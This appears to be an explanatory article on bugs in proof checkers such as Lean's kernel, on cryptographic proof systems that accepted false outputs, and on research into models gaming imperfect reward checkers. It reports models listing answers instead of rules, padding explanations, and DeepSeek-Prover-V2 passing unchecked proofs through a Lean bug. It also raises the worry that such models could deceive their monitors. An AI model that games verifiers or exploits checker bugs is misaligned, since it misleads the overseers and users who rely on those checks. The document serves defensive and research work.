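The bug was in how the kernel processed one kind of nested definition for new data types. The kernel discarded certain parts of the definition before checking them, so a meaningless part could go unnoticed. Lean normally checks these parts before they reach the kernel, so only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. De Moura classifies the bug as a programming error rather than a flaw in Lean's logic.

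Nanoda did check those parts, but it had an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs, because the meaningless part that Lean's kernel never checked was of a kind that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

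Lean's release notes (2026) state that the bug could also be exploited through Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the vulnerability as medium severity, with a score of 6.8 out of 10.

This was Lean's second kernel repair in a week. According to the notes for the Lean release of 22 July 2026, Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, which keeps the two apart.

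*Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. Lean 4 has a different kernel and many more users, so the two records aren't directly comparable. AI has also made searching for contradictions much easier, and an old kernel may have no known bugs only because nobody searched it hard.

Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted 74 closed and 9 open reports for Agda labeled as proofs of "False". The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of its critical bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle as well.

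### Bugs outside the kernel

A system can accept false theorems even when its kernel works perfectly. In September 2026 a security company used GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code and found two conflicting versions of a function for cutting up text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Lean can use either version in a proof, so the company could use both to prove that an empty text is not empty. From that contradiction it derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The Lean team fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days.

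Proofs can also rest on software that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Claude, which had not been told that the code was verified, ran more than 105 million tests on the program in about 19 hours.

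Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, an excellent result for this kind of program. But it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs use. Given an impossibly large request, the runtime could reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. Claude also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The theorem about compression was still valid, but it covered neither the runtime nor the archive reader.

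Cryptographic proof systems, which can confirm a program's output without running it again, have failed more seriously. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems that accepted proofs of false outputs. On a blockchain, a false output could credit an account with money that never existed.

These systems compute the checker's random questions from the prover's own messages. This is safe only if every value in the claim goes into the calculation, so that the prover must commit to its claim before it learns the questions. All six systems left some values out. In a simplified example, the true outputs are 10 and 4, and the checker compares only a weighted sum. With weights of 3 and 5, the correct sum is 50. A prover that sees the weights first can claim 5 and 7, because 3 × 5 + 5 × 7 is also 50. If the prover had to name its outputs first, and the weights were large and random,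 the checker would almost certainly reject a false pair.

Each fix took one or two lines of code. Four of the teams made theirs within a week, and the other two took about three and four months. OtterSec blames the error partly on research papers, which usually describe a live exchange and leave programmers to work out which values to include when there isn't one.

### Finding the bugs

No single defense would have caught all of these bugs. Checking a proof with a second kernel helps when that kernel was designed independently. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied the design of that part. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch in Rust that checks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. At that speed, running a second or third kernel takes little time.

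Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many kernels on the same proofs, including invalid ones they should reject. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* lists an experimental version of nanoda that rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. A disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone, according to slides from Lean (2026). But these tests show only that a kernel resists the tricks people have thought of so far.

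Exporting a proof as plain data, as comparator does, keeps the model's code away from the kernel and lets people inspect a suspicious proof safely. When people wrote the faulty definition in Kumar's proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejected it before it reached the kernel.

Listing a theorem's axioms takes one command and exposes the Trail of Bits "proof". The list shows a fourth axiom besides Lean's three standard ones, which means the proof relies on compiled code. The same check rules out this problem in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs only the standard three. It is less helpful for Szeider's theorems about SAT problems, which rely on compiled code for legitimate reasons.

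Fuzzing found the memory error in Lean's runtime, but it probably would not have found the flaws in the cryptographic systems, because a random change to a proof almost never produces the exact values needed to fool the checker. The developers' own tests used honest provers. To find the flaws, someone had to read the protocols and work out what a dishonest prover could do.

### Checkers that test only part of the task

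A checker can also work as its programmer intended and still accept useless output. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and shows which go east and which go west. The model has to give a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gets every direction right.

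A model can pass by listing the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. This list explains nothing and can't be used on a new train. To detect such lists, the researchers built a second checker that first gives all the trains and cars new names. A real rule still works after the renaming, but the list fails because no train is called train 0 anymore.

| Model | Answers that passed only the first checker |
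|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 |

Only models trained with verifiable rewards gave these shortcut answers, although the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Most of the shortcuts appeared on the harder puzzles. Some were plain lists, while others were lists disguised as rules. OLMo-3.1 received more of the same training as OLMo-3 32B, which suggests that the extra training produced the shortcuts.

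Helff and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. For the copy trained with the first checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the first checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's score leveled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap. This is good evidence that training with a partial checker can teach a model to cheat, though it comes from a single pair of runs on one type of puzzle.

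Arunkumar V and Gandhudi compared several imperfect checkers on a task where a program can compute the true quality of every output. The model has to explain why a policy allows or blocks a request from an AI agent. Each request is described by ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

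One of the checkers tests only whether the features the model cites are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it, those three plus five irrelevant ones also do, so the checker never penalizes padding. The table shows the true quality of a 4-billion-parameter model's explanations after 150 training steps. Before training, the score was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

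| Checker used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features enough? | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Does the explanation include the features that matter? | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.714 |
| Exact checker with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact checker with an outdated policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

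In the run that ended at 0.667, the padding-blind checker gave the model 0.940. The model had learned to cite between seven and eight features, up from about six.

The checker that looked only at the decision failed differently. Almost every answer had the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. The outdated policy gave many wrong scores but did no harm, because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training depends more on those rankings than on the scores.

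The researchers could estimate this risk without training a model, by measuring how often each checker ranked the worse of two sample explanations higher. The checker that ignored padding did so 21% of the time, while the one that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, the checker that ignored padding again did worse than the exact one in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. The shortfall was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference.

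Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing to find flaws that let wrong answers pass checkers that supply rewards. Ray wrote checkers with common mistakes, such as accepting a mathematics answer if the right number appears anywhere in it, and tested them on generated wrong answers. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong commands to software tools and 56% of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of the same answers.

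Simple search programs soon found the gaps. In 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, they needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed. A small learning program that chose among fixed answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 17% of its answers were correct. Ray planted the bugs and didn't train a neural network, so these figures show how easily a search can exploit such bugs, not how common they are. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted all ten answers that mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer.

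Stricter checkers can reject good answers in an unfamiliar format. In Ray's tests, a checker that required a clearly marked final answer accepted no wrong answers but could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify.

### Does training find the gaps by itself?

Nobody told the models in these experiments to cheat. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two opposing accounts of such cases. In one, reinforcement learning works well despite a checker's mistakes, and any cheating was already present in the model before training. In the other, training makes the cheating more common.

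Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found evidence for the first account. The experiment used a well-known set of Python exercises with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass. Another project added about 105 more tests per exercise. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, then repeated this with five random seeds.

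The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points. But on new exercises, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained without them. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward despite failing the extra tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The share of wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Two other small models gave similar results.

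The results probably differ from those on the train puzzles because one shortcut works more widely than the other. Listing the answers works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to try it on the next one, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests earns a reward on only one exercise. Longer training may matter too, since the gap in the train experiment appeared only after 250 steps. If the first explanation is right, a general flaw in a proof checker would be much more dangerous than scattered weak problem statements.

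In the one known case in Lean, a bug in older versions let a command that searches for a proof step report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug. They conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a model might use this ordinary command without having learned anything about the bug. But the case shows that a trained model can get an unchecked proof past Lean without a person designing the attack.

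A wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so developers can't count on noticing it from the training record. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that, in its setting, even the complete record gives no advantage in detecting such answers. Someone has to examine a sample of the accepted answers by other means. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also derives a way to use those results to correct the training.

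### A bet on Lean

Two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, have publicly bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass comparator even though it exploits a bug or its statement is subtly wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it in public, and finding the flaw must take at least 48 hours. Kumar's proof would not have counted, because reviewers could see what was wrong.

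Max expects such a proof to appear, because AI companies have strong reasons to train on Lean and models trained with reinforcement learning have a long record of cheating. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max points out that outsiders can't tell whether the company found all of them by searching or whether models exploited some during training. A model that learned to beat both the kernel and the people monitoring the model might also be good at deceiving people in general.

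Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but he expects experts to recognize the exploits quickly. An attack on the kernel must leave a trace in the exported proof, which people can examine with many different tools. Most tricks also need unusual commands that are easy to search for. He is less confident about tricks buried in enormous proofs, and says he gave less thought to misleading statements.

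A reader who replied to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argued that Lean's weaknesses come from its developers' priorities, not from any basic difficulty. Lean's original users were mathematicians who had no reason to attack it. Its developers have since released comparator and promised more testing and more independent checkers.

For published theorems, the evidence so far favors Thomas. The known kernel bugs were easy to recognize once someone had a suspicious proof to examine, and the Collatz repair took an hour. Bugs are harder to catch during training, because a run may check millions of proofs with no expert reading any of them. A model could be rewarded for weeks for false proofs that rely on a bug people would spot in an afternoon. Developers who save the proofs can later run them through a corrected kernel to find the false ones, but the model will already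 have learned from them, and the developers would have to go back to an earlier version or train it again.
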